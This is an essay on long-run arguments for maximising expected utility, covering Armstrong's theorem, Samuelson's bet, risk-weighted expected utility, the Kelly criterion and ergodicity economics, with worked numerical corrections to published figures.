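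### Armstrong's result

Armstrong replaces independence with two conditions about a lottery's mean, μ, and its standard deviation, which measures how far results typically are from the mean.

- Standard deviation bound: for every ε above 0 there is a δ above 0 such that, for every positive μ, the agent prefers any lottery with mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ to a certain (1−ε)μ. In other words, it values a narrow enough lottery at almost its mean.
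- No love of risk: the agent never prefers a lottery with a positive mean μ to a certain μ.

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent lotteries, all with the same mean b above 0 and a standard deviation of at most K. If it accepts them all, the total has mean nb. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent lotteries add up, so the total has a variance of at most nK² and a standard deviation of at most K√n. The standard deviation is therefore at most K/(b√n) times the mean, and this bound shrinks as n grows.

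For any small ε, the first condition gives a δ. Once n exceeds (K/bδ)², the spread is below δ times the mean, so the agent prefers accepting every lottery to getting (1−ε)nb for certain. If it instead refuses more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the rest have a mean below (1−ε)nb, and by the second condition they are no better than getting that mean for certain. Refusing so many is therefore worse than accepting them all. As n grows, the agent can refuse only a smaller and smaller fraction.

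The proof also covers plans that depend on earlier results, such as stopping after a bad run. The mean of such a plan is b times the average number of lotteries it accepts, so a plan that refuses too many on average is worse than accepting every lottery. Armstrong extended the result to lotteries with different means, all above some fixed positive amount. In that case, the agent must accept lotteries whose means add up to nearly all of the total mean on offer.

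For example, a bet costs $1 and returns $2.50 half the time. The agent gains $1.50 or loses $1, which gives a mean of $0.25 and a standard deviation of $1.25.

| Bets accepted | Average total gain | Standard deviation | Spread as a share of the average | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | $1.25 | 500% | 50% |
| 10 | $2.50 | $3.95 | 158% | 17% |
| 100 | $25 | $12.50 | 50% | 1.8% |
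| 10,000 | $2,500 | $125 | 5% | Negligible |

Suppose the agent values any lottery at more than 90% of its mean when the spread is below 5% of the mean. Then ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, and if somebody offers the agent more than 10,000 of these bets, it must accept over 90% of them, though the proof does not establish whether it should accept a single bet.

### An average of what?

Armstrong's conditions are meaningful only relative to a utility scale. A lottery with a 99.999% chance of £1, and otherwise nothing, is narrow when measured in pounds. If the agent assigns a utility of 1 to £1 and minus ten billion to getting nothing, the same lottery has a mean of about minus 100,000 and is very wide. After two readers pointed this out, Armstrong added a note that the utility function has to be chosen in advance.

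Armstrong's proof takes the scale of value as given, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms produce the utility function from the agent's preferences. The proof also adds the results of separate lotteries together, so the scale has to measure something whose amounts add up, such as money or the number of lives saved. Utility usually doesn't add up this way, since a second million dollars may be worth less to you than the first. Armstrong wrote that "expected utility sneaks in via aggregation", but the proof shows only that an agent with many gambles ahead will nearly maximise expected value. It also assumes that gains add instead of compounding, and that no gamble can kill the agent before it takes the rest.

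### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), had called a similar line of thought a fallacy. He once offered his lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, quotes one colleague who refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but who said he would gladly take a hundred such bets.

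A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. It isn't obvious what is wrong with wanting the hundred bets and refusing a single one. But the hundred are riskier in some ways. Although the spread falls relative to the average, the standard deviation rises from $150 to $1,500, and the worst possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

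Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser can't have these preferences if it would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth it might reach while taking the hundred. Whatever its wealth after 99 bets, it would rather not take another, so it prefers 99 bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The proof evaluates the last bet separately at each level of wealth and then averages the results. Independence permits this step, but an agent that doesn't satisfy the axiom need not accept it.

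Refusing the bet at every level of wealth means that the next $200 always adds less utility than the last $100 did. If extra money never becomes more valuable as wealth rises, the second $100 of that $200 is worth no more than the first, so it is worth less than half as much as the last $100 was. The value of an extra $100 therefore falls by more than half each time wealth rises by $200, and after a rise of $2,000 it is below a thousandth of what it was. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2019) makes a similar calculation in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* to show why such a person would turn down even very attractive large gambles.

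The colleague could still have been maximising expected utility if he would have accepted the bet at some other level of wealth. Suppose he counts each dollar below his present wealth as 2.5 times as important as each dollar above it. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses. Two bets give him a quarter chance of gaining $400, a half chance of gaining $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. Together they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts. He obeys all four axioms, but he would refuse a single bet only while his wealth was within about $33 of where it started, so Samuelson's premise doesn't hold.

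Ross (1999) concluded in *Adding Risks* that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Samuelson himself had warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be worth accepting if single losses became acceptable at higher incomes and the penalty for losses stayed finite at lower incomes.

But getting less cautious with wealth doesn't always make a person more willing to accept a longer series of bets. Suppose the utility of having W dollars is −1/W, so that a person gets less cautious as W rises. By Whelan's calculations, such a person needs just over $400 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with $420 would take one bet and refuse two, the reverse of what the colleague wanted, because two losses would leave them with $220 and −1/W falls very steeply as wealth approaches zero.

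Whelan considers only bets that leave the person with some money. Since a hundred bets could lose $10,000, he assumes the colleague has $10,001 and tries utility functions in which a number γ measures caution (−1/W is the case where γ is 2). The colleague would need a γ above 48 to refuse one bet but below about 8.5 to accept a hundred. Whelan thinks the colleague was probably averse to losses as such, or joking. He also notes a result by the economist Christian Gollier that people who grow less cautious as they get richer will accept bets they would refuse alone if the bets come in a sequence they can stop at any time. This doesn't describe the colleague, who asked for all hundred bets.

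### An agent that never changes its mind

One family of expected utility maximisers does satisfy Samuelson's premise. Suppose an agent's utility for m dollars is −exp(−am), where a is a positive number that measures its caution. Let X be the result of one bet and g the average of exp(−aX). Because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, n independent bets have an expected utility of −gⁿ. Refusing them has a utility of −1, if we take the agent's present wealth as zero. If g is above 1, the agent refuses one bet, and it also refuses any number of them because gⁿ is above 1 too.

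With Samuelson's bet and a = 0.005, g is ½exp(−1) + ½exp(0.5), or about 1.0083. The agent would pay up to $1.65 to avoid one bet and up to $165 to avoid a hundred, even though a hundred bets would earn it $5,000 on average and almost certainly make a profit. Earlier wins and losses don't change this, because they multiply both sides of the comparison by the same number.

This agent obeys independence and the other three axioms, but it violates Armstrong's standard deviation bound. A million bets have an average total of $50 million and a spread of only 0.3% of that, yet the agent would rather lose $1.65 million than take them. Armstrong described his conditions as considerably weaker than independence. They may be easier to accept, but independence doesn't imply them, so they rule out some preferences that the four axioms allow.

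Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* sets such agents aside as extraordinarily risk-averse. That seems fair, since the agent with a = 0.005 would rather lose $14,000 for certain than face a one in 10³⁰ chance of losing $28,000. Zhao excludes this agent by adopting Ross's condition that U(x)exp(ax) must approach zero for every positive a as x goes to minus infinity. The chance of an overall loss shrinks exponentially as good bets accumulate, so an agent eventually accepts them if the disutility of large losses doesn't grow just as fast.

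This condition compares accepting bets with doing nothing. Zhao also wants to compare two long series of lotteries. In his main example, an official can save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving all 1,000 or nobody, and the two series come from always choosing the safe rescue or always choosing the risky one. He argues that if you already hold the safe series, swapping it for the risky one is like accepting a new series of bets with positive averages, which you will do if the series is long enough.

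This step has a gap, because the length of series required can depend on what you already hold, and that grows with every safe rescue. Suppose an official's utility is 1 − exp(−v/400) when v people are saved, and falls only linearly when v is negative. This satisfies Zhao's condition. After n safe choices, the official's utility falls short of 1 by 0.368ⁿ. After n risky choices, the average shortfall is 0.541ⁿ, which is larger for every n, so the official always prefers the safe series. Zhao's condition allows this because it limits only how bad large losses can be, and a rescue never saves fewer than zero people. Excluding this official as well would require a condition on large gains.

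### Thoma's argument against risk-weighted expected utility

Risk-weighted expected utility easily explains the colleague's preferences. Suppose he values money in proportion to its amount and, like the agent in the Allais example, weights each gain by the square of its probability, r(p) = p². One bet loses $100 at worst, and he has an even chance of doing $300 better. The bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 to him, so he refuses it.

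If you draw twice independently from a lottery, the chance that both draws give at least x is the square of the chance that a single draw does. This rule therefore values a lottery at the average of the worse of two independent draws, which equals the mean minus half the average gap between the draws. For n of Samuelson's bets, the value is 50n − 150n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n.

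| Number of bets | Value of all of them together | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $236 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 1,000 | $47,324 | $47.32 |

The agent accepts a package of three or more bets, and the package's value per bet approaches the average gain of $50 as the number of bets grows. Thoma gives the value of a hundred bets as $4,004.56, but the formula gives about $4,155. Her argument doesn't depend on the difference.

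The half-gap between two draws is at most about 0.71 times the standard deviation, so this agent also satisfies Armstrong's bound, and his theorem applies to it even though it violates independence. Thoma's objection to the whole theory combines this convergence with two claims about how people should make decisions.

She first assumes that the agent is resolute. If it will face Samuelson's bet on a hundred consecutive days, its best plan is to accept every time, and it accepts today because the plan requires it. Defenders of risk-weighted expected utility have a reason to grant this assumption, because resolute choice protects agents from money pumps when they violate independence.

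Thoma also claims that a rational person tries to choose as they would if they considered everything relevant to the decision. For a resolute agent of this kind, that includes every other risky choice in its life. In her example, a person chooses each day between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and taking a train that may be early or late. If the stakes resemble those of Samuelson's bet, the person will cycle when planning two days at a time and take the train when planning three. Adding lunch at a risky restaurant to the two-day plan can also make them take the train, even though lunch has nothing to do with the train. Only a plan for a whole life avoids this arbitrariness, and in that plan the agent treats small gambles almost exactly as an expected value maximiser would.

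If Thoma is right, the theory can't justify the colleague's refusal, even though such refusals are among the main reasons for proposing the theory. She thinks he must have ignored the other risks in his life, since he was probably taking less favourable gambles every day by keeping his retirement savings in shares.

A defender could let agents plan over whatever period they like, or drop the demand for resoluteness. But then an agent with a fixed risk function might accept all, some or none of the bets. Buchak intended the function to describe a stable trait, how cautious or venturesome a person is, and Thoma argues that it would no longer do so. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this problem if the gambles are independent and winning one doesn't change the utility of winning another. The value of the series is then the sum of the values of its parts, however the agent groups them.

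### Where the agreement breaks down

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson extends Thoma's argument to expected utility maximisers who are cautious about some quantity, such as lives saved, and then argues that the argument proves less than it seems to. In his main example, a donor can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people, which cures slightly more people on average (1.01 rather than 1).

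Wilkinson's Theorem 1 concerns agents whose absolute risk aversion, which measures their reluctance to take a bet of fixed size, always rises or always falls as they gain more. It states that if one option has a higher average than another, every such agent will prefer enough repetitions of the first to the same number of repetitions of the second. As worded, the theorem is false. One counterexample is an agent with the utility function −exp(−v) − exp(−2v), whose absolute risk aversion falls steadily from near 2 to near 1. Suppose each bet gives this agent an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1. Each exponential behaves as in the earlier example, so the expected utility of n bets is about −1.43ⁿ − 3.70ⁿ. This is below the −2 from refusing even for one bet, and it falls further as n grows.

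The proof fails because it shows that a very bad total is unlikely but does not account for how fast the utility of that total falls as n grows. Ross's condition excludes this function, so a corrected theorem would need a similar limit on how fast utility can fall.

Wilkinson's theorem about risk-weighted expected utility doesn't have this problem when utility is proportional to value, but some of his figures are wrong. Under the squared rule, 10,000 risky donations are worth about 9,530, which is less than 10,000 certain cures. He gives their value as about 10,100, which is actually their average. Under the formula, the agent switches to the risky donation after about 320,000 repetitions, but he gives 11. His figures for ordinary expected utility are roughly right. The switch comes after about 2,500 repetitions if utility is the square root of the number cured, and after about 5,000 if it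 is the logarithm of that number plus one.

These corrections help Wilkinson's case. Nobody makes 320,000 donations, so even a moderately cautious donor can keep choosing the certain cure if the series offers only that and the lobbying donation. Wilkinson thought only agents with more extreme attitudes could do this.

He also points out that the theories never agree with expected value about options with equal averages. Compare one certain cure with a fair coin toss that gives two cures or none. Under the squared rule, a hundred tosses are worth 94.4 cures, while a hundred certain cures are worth 100. The certain cures stay ahead however many times the choice is repeated. But exact ties are rare. If the better result of each toss were worth 2.02 instead of 2, the agent would prefer the tosses after about 3,250 repetitions.

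High stakes are a more serious exception. Thoma suggested that a choice need not be repeated, because many other small gambles would have the same effect. Wilkinson shows that this is right for any two options with different averages if there are enough other gambles, but the number needed may be enormous. In another of Zhao's examples, you have won $50,000 for charity on a game show. You can keep it or risk it all for a 10% chance of $1 million, and every dollar does the same amount of good. Under the squared rule the gamble is worth only $10,000, so you keep the $50,000.

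Suppose you will also accept 10,000 of Samuelson's bets for the same charity. This reduces the advantage of stopping only from $40,000 to about $38,500. The bets together have a standard deviation of $15,000, which is small compared with the difference between winning a million and winning nothing. You would need about seven and a half million bets before you preferred trying for the million to stopping.

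Thoma limits her conclusion to small stakes. Wilkinson replies that a theory is still a real alternative to expected utility theory if it gives different answers about the largest decisions, such as whether a political leader should start a war. That seems right, especially for moral decisions. Thoma's argument is a bigger problem for the everyday examples of caution that make the theory attractive. Wilkinson answers that an agent with a more cautious risk function would still play safe in those cases, and that a function which produces only mild caution over a lifetime shouldn't count as extreme. This preserves the examples, but it changes what the risk function means, because we can no longer judge whether one is reasonable by imagining a single bet.

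### Can one choice borrow its justification from the others?

Armstrong wrote that an agent without independence has to consider its lotteries as a whole. But it usually makes its choices one at a time. Stefánsson (2020) argues in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* that Samuelson's colleague, choosing this way, would refuse all hundred bets even if he kept the whole series in mind.

Suppose he learns the result of each bet before the next offer. At the 100th offer, the other results are settled and he faces a single bet, which he refuses. At the 99th offer he knows he will refuse the 100th, so he in effect faces a single bet again and refuses it too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier offer, so he refuses every bet, though he would have preferred to take them all. Stefánsson compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does what is best for them and all end up worse off,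 except that here the players are the same person at different times.

Under the squared rule, the colleague would pay up to about $4,155 at the start to be forced to accept every bet. Stefánsson does not think this makes the colleague irrational. A person can intend to accept tomorrow's bet but can't make tomorrow's choice today, and Stefánsson holds that it is never rational to choose against what you prefer at the time. He adds that anyone who defends resolute choice here should also expect strangers to cooperate in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, and few people believe they would.

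Zhao takes the opposite view. He thinks someone who prefers a lifetime of risky choices but plays safe each time fails to see how their decisions add up. In his view, to think of yourself as one person over time, you have to let your long-term preferences guide what you do now, as when you put up with exercise for your health. He admits the argument doesn't apply to everyone. If an official near retirement and one at the start of a career face the same epidemic, and each makes the best plan for the decisions they have left, the older one may play safe while the younger one must take the risk. Zhao finds this less strange than it looks, because past commitments such as promises also change what we ought to do. He also excludes decisions whose stakes are far higher than those of all the others.

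The colleague may not need a lifelong plan if he already has other unresolved risks. Under the squared rule, a single bet is worth −$25, but two unresolved bets together are worth −$12.50. So if he has taken one bet and is waiting for the result, a second improves his position by $12.50, and he would accept it. Stefánsson's argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each result arrives before the next offer.

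Wilkinson uses a similar point to show that early in life, sophisticated agents often choose the option with the highest expected value. Even their safer future choices usually carry some risk, and when there is enough of this risk ahead, they value today's gamble at close to its average. Near the end of life, little of that risk is left, so they become more cautious. He compares this to the usual advice to move savings into safer investments before retirement.

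Open risks change the lottery that today's choice produces, so they give a reason to choose differently even to someone who cares only about outcomes that are still undecided. A bet that the colleague settled last year, or will refuse next year, doesn't change that lottery. He could take such bets into account only by following a plan because it was a good plan, and Stefánsson's objection to resolute choice would then apply.

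In *On expected utility*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) asks whether the long-run argument for maximising an average applies to a choice made only once. He imagines choosing between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. Over many independent repetitions, the risky option would almost certainly save about ten times as many people. But somebody who makes this choice once and never makes another has no other gambles to average it with. Carlsmith still favours the risky option, but argues that the appeal to the long run can't explain why.

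He thinks careers come close to this. You can change career only a few times, and you may never find out whether your work made a difference. Repetition also doesn't help when the same fact decides every gamble. Suppose the thousand people survive only if certain digits of pi are all odd. If those digits aren't all odd, you can take the gamble as often as you like and never save anyone.

Zhao would reply that other people also face risky decisions, and that we should all follow the rule whose results we would prefer if everyone followed it. A single official's choice is then one of a series made by disease agencies around the world. But the risks have to be independent across people too. In Carlsmith's example, there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and everyone who maximises expected value works on stopping it. However many of them there are, there is still a 95%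 chance that all their work is irrelevant. Sometimes nobody else shares your aim. Carlsmith's Bob wants to eat as many corn fritters as possible, and he can't appeal to a community that wants Bob to eat as many as possible.

Carlsmith concludes that the case for expected utility in such choices must rest on the theorems that derive it from conditions on rational preference. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assumes the independence axiom that Armstrong was trying to do without.

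## What changes when gains and losses compound?

Samuelson's bets pay fixed amounts, so the results of many bets add up. When money is invested, however, a gain increases the sum that the next gain or loss applies to, so the results multiply. Repetition then favours a different rule.

### A good bet that ruins almost everyone

In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a betting game to test the claim that maximising expected utility will probably bring you a lot of actual utility over time. You start with £1, and your utility is the number of pounds you have. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and you may bet all your money on each toss. Heads returns three times your stake, and tails loses it.

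Suppose you start with £1 and can bet on a fair coin that returns £3 for each pound staked if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A pound staked returns £1.50 on average, so you bet everything every time. After ten rounds your average wealth is 1.5¹⁰, or about £57.67. But you have money left only if all ten tosses land heads, which happens in 1 case in 1,024 and leaves you with £59,049.

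You still stake every pound if you plan further ahead, however many rounds remain. Suppose each pound you hold after this round will grow to c pounds on average by the end. A pound you stake now is then worth 1.5c on average, compared with c if you keep it back.

Now suppose you can stake any share f of your wealth each round. Heads multiplies your wealth by 1 + 2f, and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long game about half the tosses land heads, so a typical pair of rounds multiplies your wealth by (1 + 2f)(1 − f) = 1 + f − 2f². This is largest when f is one quarter. Your wealth then grows by 12.5% every two rounds, or about 6% a round.

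The same share maximises the expected logarithm of your wealth, because ½log(1 + 2f) + ½log(1 − f) is half the logarithm of that product. John Kelly published the rule in 1956, and the resulting stake is called the Kelly share.

| Share staked | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round | Average after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3.9% | £132 | £47 |
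| 25% | 12.5% | 6.1% | £130,000 | £361 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | £4.9 billion | £1 |
| 75% | 37.5% | −20.9% | £68 trillion | Less than a penny |
| 100% | 50% | Total loss | £4 × 10¹⁷ | Nothing |

### The law of large numbers applies to logarithms

When gains add up, the total gain per round approaches the expected gain, by the law of large numbers. When they compound, final wealth is a product, but its logarithm is a sum with one term for each round. By the same law, the growth rate approaches the expected logarithm of the growth factor, so over many rounds the rule that maximises this expected logarithm, rather than the expected gain, yields the highest growth rate.

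Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply to wealth that compounds, because it requires the spread of the total to shrink relative to the mean. If you bet the Kelly share each round, the standard deviation of your wealth is 137% of its mean after ten rounds and about 19,400% after a hundred. If we measure value by the logarithm of wealth, the results of the rounds add instead of multiplying and the theorem can apply, but it then supports maximising the average logarithm. Armstrong had to choose a scale of value in advance, and here that choice determines which rule repetition supports.

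A predictable growth rate doesn't make final wealth predictable. If you bet the Kelly share, replacing one tail with a head doubles your final wealth. A hundred tosses give between 45 and 55 heads about 73% of the time. Across that range, the growth rate varies from 2.5% to 9.8% a round, and final wealth from £11 to £11,600.

### What does overtaking prove?

A Kelly bettor will almost surely overtake anyone who always stakes a different share of their wealth, and stay ahead. The logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's is a sum of independent terms. These terms have a positive average because the Kelly share maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so by the law of large numbers the sum grows without limit.

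The Kelly bettor is ahead of a rival who stakes half their wealth on each toss whenever fewer than about 58.5% of the tosses have landed heads. The chance of this is 62% after ten tosses and 96% after a hundred. After a thousand, the chance that the Kelly bettor is not ahead is below one in ten million.

Yet some expected utility maximisers should stake half. Suppose the utility of wealth W is √W. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so expected utility after n rounds is the one-round average raised to the power n. That average is about 1.061 with a stake of one half and 1.045 with the Kelly share. After a hundred rounds, expected utility is 361 for staking half and 85 for the Kelly share, and the gap keeps widening. This agent prefers to stake half even though it knows that the Kelly bettor will almost surely end up richer, because in the rare cases where staking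 half does better, the difference in wealth is enormous.

Samuelson made this objection to the Kelly rule. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, quotes a 1974 paper in which Robert Merton and Samuelson complained that the law of large numbers had "tempted various writers" to hope that the logarithm could replace any other utility function. The proof about overtaking is correct, but it shows only who will probably be ahead, and an agent may also care by how much.

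To conclude from overtaking that a policy is irrational, we need the further principle that a policy is irrational if it almost surely ends up worse than some other policy in an infinite series of choices. The philosopher Alexander Pruss stated this principle in the comments under Schwarz's post. He pointed out that it conflicts with always maximising expected utility, since there are series in which the maximiser almost surely loses. He also thought that Schwarz's own long-run argument for expected utility relied on the principle. Schwarz granted the point and said that perhaps one shouldn't always maximise expected utility. An agent with utility √W can instead reject the principle, but then it can't use long-run results to justify its own rule.

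### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators think growth over time should replace expected utility as the starting point of decision theory. They call their programme ergodicity economics. In their usage, a quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over time.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018, last revised September 2026) uses a coin toss that raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it typically shrinks by about 5% a round. If you start with £100, after a hundred rounds your average wealth is about £13,150, your median wealth is 52 pence, and you have about a 14% chance of a profit.

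Peters and Adamou object that the average is taken over imaginary gamblers whose winnings you can't share. Their agent instead chooses the process that will almost surely leave it richer if it waits long enough. To compare processes, they look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, which they call the ergodicity transformation. This function is wealth itself when wealth changes by fixed amounts, and the logarithm of wealth when wealth compounds. They also show that it is the square root of wealth in a process where the fluctuations grow with the square root of wealth.

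Their central result is that maximising growth and maximising expected utility lead to the same choices if the utility function is the ergodicity transformation. They conclude that people's caution should depend more on their circumstances than on their personalities.

They also write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", and that anyone with a different utility function is guaranteed to lose utility over time. The second claim is too strong. In Schwarz's game, an agent with utility −1/W stakes about 12% of its wealth each round. Its wealth typically grows by 4.5% a round, so its utility almost surely rises over time. The Kelly bettor almost surely ends up with more wealth, and so with more of anything that increases with wealth, but an agent that rejects the Kelly rule already knows this.

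Maximising expected log wealth is a form of expected utility maximisation, which is the simplest reply to the programme. Peters noted in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that his solution was mathematically equivalent to Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century use of logarithmic utility, though he justified it differently. An agent that refuses the coin toss because it might lose 40% of its wealth can obey all four axioms.

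Toda compares the growth rule with expected utility by asking how much of their wealth an investor should put into shares. Suppose shares return m more than a safe asset on average, with a volatility of σ. The growth rule invests a fraction m/σ². An expected utility maximiser invests m/(γσ²), where γ is the measure of caution that Whelan used for Samuelson's colleague. The two agree only when γ is 1, which is the case of logarithmic utility. If shares return 5 percentage points more with a volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts 125% of the investor's wealth into shares, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with utility −1/W, for whom γ is 2, puts in 62.5%.

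Toda grants that this comparison won't persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility theory. He mainly objects that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science. That seems overstated, since he himself describes the investment rule as testable, and Peters and Adamou predict that people's apparent utility functions will change with the way their wealth grows.

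He also asks what the growth rule recommends to somebody who earns a wage, spends some of it and saves for retirement. This challenge is harder to answer, and Peters and Adamou's equations suggest why. Their consistency condition fails if savings earn interest in proportion to their size but suffer shocks of a fixed size, and then no utility function gives the match Peters and Adamou want.

The growth rule differs from a fixed logarithm in some games. Suppose you have £10, and a coin toss either cubes your wealth or leaves you with £1. The logarithm of your wealth triples or falls to zero, so an agent with logarithmic utility accepts every time, like the gambler in Schwarz's game, and almost surely ends up with £1. Peters and Adamou's agent refuses, because it will almost surely be richer if it keeps the £10. Logarithmic utility therefore doesn't solve Schwarz's problem in general, because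 if utility has no upper limit, someone can always design a game that either triples it or reduces it to zero.

### Does a growth maximiser violate independence?

*On The Independence Axiom* used Peters's growth-maximising agent as its main example. The agent acts as if its utility were logarithmic when gains compound and linear when they add up. The post's author concluded in 2026 that the agent's utility function depends on context, which violates the independence axiom.

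A commenter replied that the agent could always maximise the expected logarithm of its final wealth. If the way wealth grows changes, each bet leads to different results, but the agent still ranks results the same way. Samuelson's bet to win $200 or lose $100 supports this reply. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts the bet whenever it has more than $200. With $10,000, it values the bet at $48.88, close to the average gain of $50. It looks like an expected value maximiser here because the stakes are small compared with its wealth.

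But the reply doesn't fully cover Peters and Adamou's agent. Suppose it has $150, so that Samuelson's bet leaves it with $350 or $50. If future bets will also pay fixed amounts, it accepts, because it gains $50 per bet on average. If future bets will instead multiply its wealth by 7/3 or 1/3, it refuses, because a win and a loss together leave it with 7/9 of what it had. Peters and Adamou accept that their agent values the same gamble differently depending on how the gamble repeats.

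If more rounds follow, the agent is choosing between different lotteries over final wealth, so its choices are consistent. If no more rounds follow, it ranks the same lottery in two ways because of bets that will never take place. That is a problem, but it doesn't violate independence, because independence applies only to an agent with a single ranking of lotteries.

The post's author also objected that Armstrong's theorem doesn't cover compound gains. When gains compound, though, the rule that does best over many repetitions is to maximise expected log wealth, and this rule also satisfies independence.

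The post also discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. The post claimed that compounding explains this, on the grounds that the growth rate is a concave function of the probability of winning, p, so averaging over the possible urns lowers it. But if you stake a share f of your wealth at even odds, the growth rate is p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f), which is linear in p, so averaging doesn't lower it. If you can bet on the same urn repeatedly and see the results, not knowing the mix can even help, because you can raise your stake once you learn that there are many black balls.

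### Who ends up with the money?

Peters and Adamou also defend their rule on evolutionary grounds, arguing that growth maximisers will accumulate more resources than others and come to dominate. This follows from the proof about overtaking when the bettors all reinvest everything and always stake a fixed share.

A commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* asked whether AI agents that obey the axiom would gain control of more resources in a free market than those that don't. The Kelly bettor overtakes the agents with utilities √W and −1/W, although all three obey the axiom. The result therefore favours one utility function over others and doesn't show that obeying the axioms is enough to survive. It also doesn't show that the losing agents are irrational, since an agent that wants to maximise the average of √W isn't trying to become the richest in the market.

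Selection doesn't always favour the logarithm either. Suppose the members of a species leave either 1.5 or 0.6 descendants each, depending on a coin toss. If one toss decides for the whole species in each generation, the population typically shrinks by about 5% a generation. If each member has its own toss, a large population grows by almost exactly 5% a generation, because good and bad luck average out. The simple average then predicts which type will spread. Peters and Adamou accept averages of this kind when many individuals actually pool their results.

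### An experiment with two kinds of gamble

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people become more cautious when gains compound. Eighteen participants gambled on two days, starting each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). On one day, nine images each added or subtracted a fixed sum, up to 428 kroner. On the other, nine different images each multiplied the participant's wealth by a factor from about one half to about two.

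Participants first learned what the images did by watching their wealth change over 334 rounds. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles. Each gamble gave an even chance of one of two images. Participants didn't see the results, but at the end of the day the experimenters picked ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their wealth.

Choices fitted a roughly linear utility function on the additive day and a roughly logarithmic one on the multiplicative day. A model in which people maximise growth predicted this change better than standard models with a stable utility function. Toda notes that Doctor, Wakker and Wang have criticised the experiment.

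The design also allows a simpler explanation. Meder and colleagues spaced the additive images evenly in kroner and the multiplicative ones evenly on a logarithmic scale. A participant might have ranked the nine images from worst to best and chosen the gamble whose two images had the higher total rank. That participant would choose the gamble with the higher average gain on the additive day and the one with the higher average logarithm on the multiplicative day, and so would seem to switch from linear to logarithmic utility without thinking about growth. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by spacing the images unevenly.

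Ten gambles are also too few for the long-run argument to have much force. After ten rounds of Schwarz's game, the Kelly bettor has only a 62% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half. The experiment is evidence that the type of gamble affects people's choices, but it doesn't show whether they should maximise growth.

### Bets that can't be added or scaled

The theory of desirable gambles, a theory of rational betting that allows for agents without exact probabilities, starts from the set of bets an agent would accept rather than from preferences between lotteries. Its axioms require the agent to refuse sure losses and accept bets that can't lose. An agent that accepts a bet must also accept any positive multiple of it, and one that accepts two bets must accept both together.

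A Kelly bettor breaks the last two rules. In Schwarz's game, staking 30% of wealth gives positive growth, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12. Two such bets on the same toss amount to staking 60%, which gives negative growth, because one win and one loss then multiply wealth by 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The bettor would accept either bet alone but not both together, and wouldn't double either one.

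*Function-coherent gambles* (2025) distinguishes two ways to relax these rules. We can give up scaling but keep addition, or give up both when gambles repeat and the rewards change over time. Wheeler (2025) develops a version for compound gains in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*. He writes each bet as a proportional change in wealth and combines bets f and g as (1 + f)(1 + g) − 1. A 50% gain and a 40% loss then make a 10% loss, whereas adding them would give a 10% gain. He also replaces doubling the stake with squaring the growth factor, as if the same result happened twice in a row.

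The logarithm turns both operations back into ordinary addition and multiplication. Wheeler concludes that the agent accepts exactly those bets for which some linear measure of the log return is at least zero. When that measure is a probability-weighted average, the agent accepts a bet exactly when its expected log return is at least zero. The agent therefore rejects Peters's coin toss, which has a negative expected log return even though its average return is 5%.

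Wheeler's proof needs one more assumption, something like completeness, to get a single measure of this kind. Without it, the axioms give a set of measures, and the agent accepts a bet only if the bet is acceptable under all of them. For example, an agent that accepts only bets that can't lose satisfies all his axioms, but no single measure describes it. With two possible states of the world, an agent described by a single measure would also accept some bets that lose in one state and gain enough in the other. With the extra assumption and a probability for each state, Wheeler's agent accepts the same bets as an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility.

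## What happens when an outcome such as death ends all further trade?

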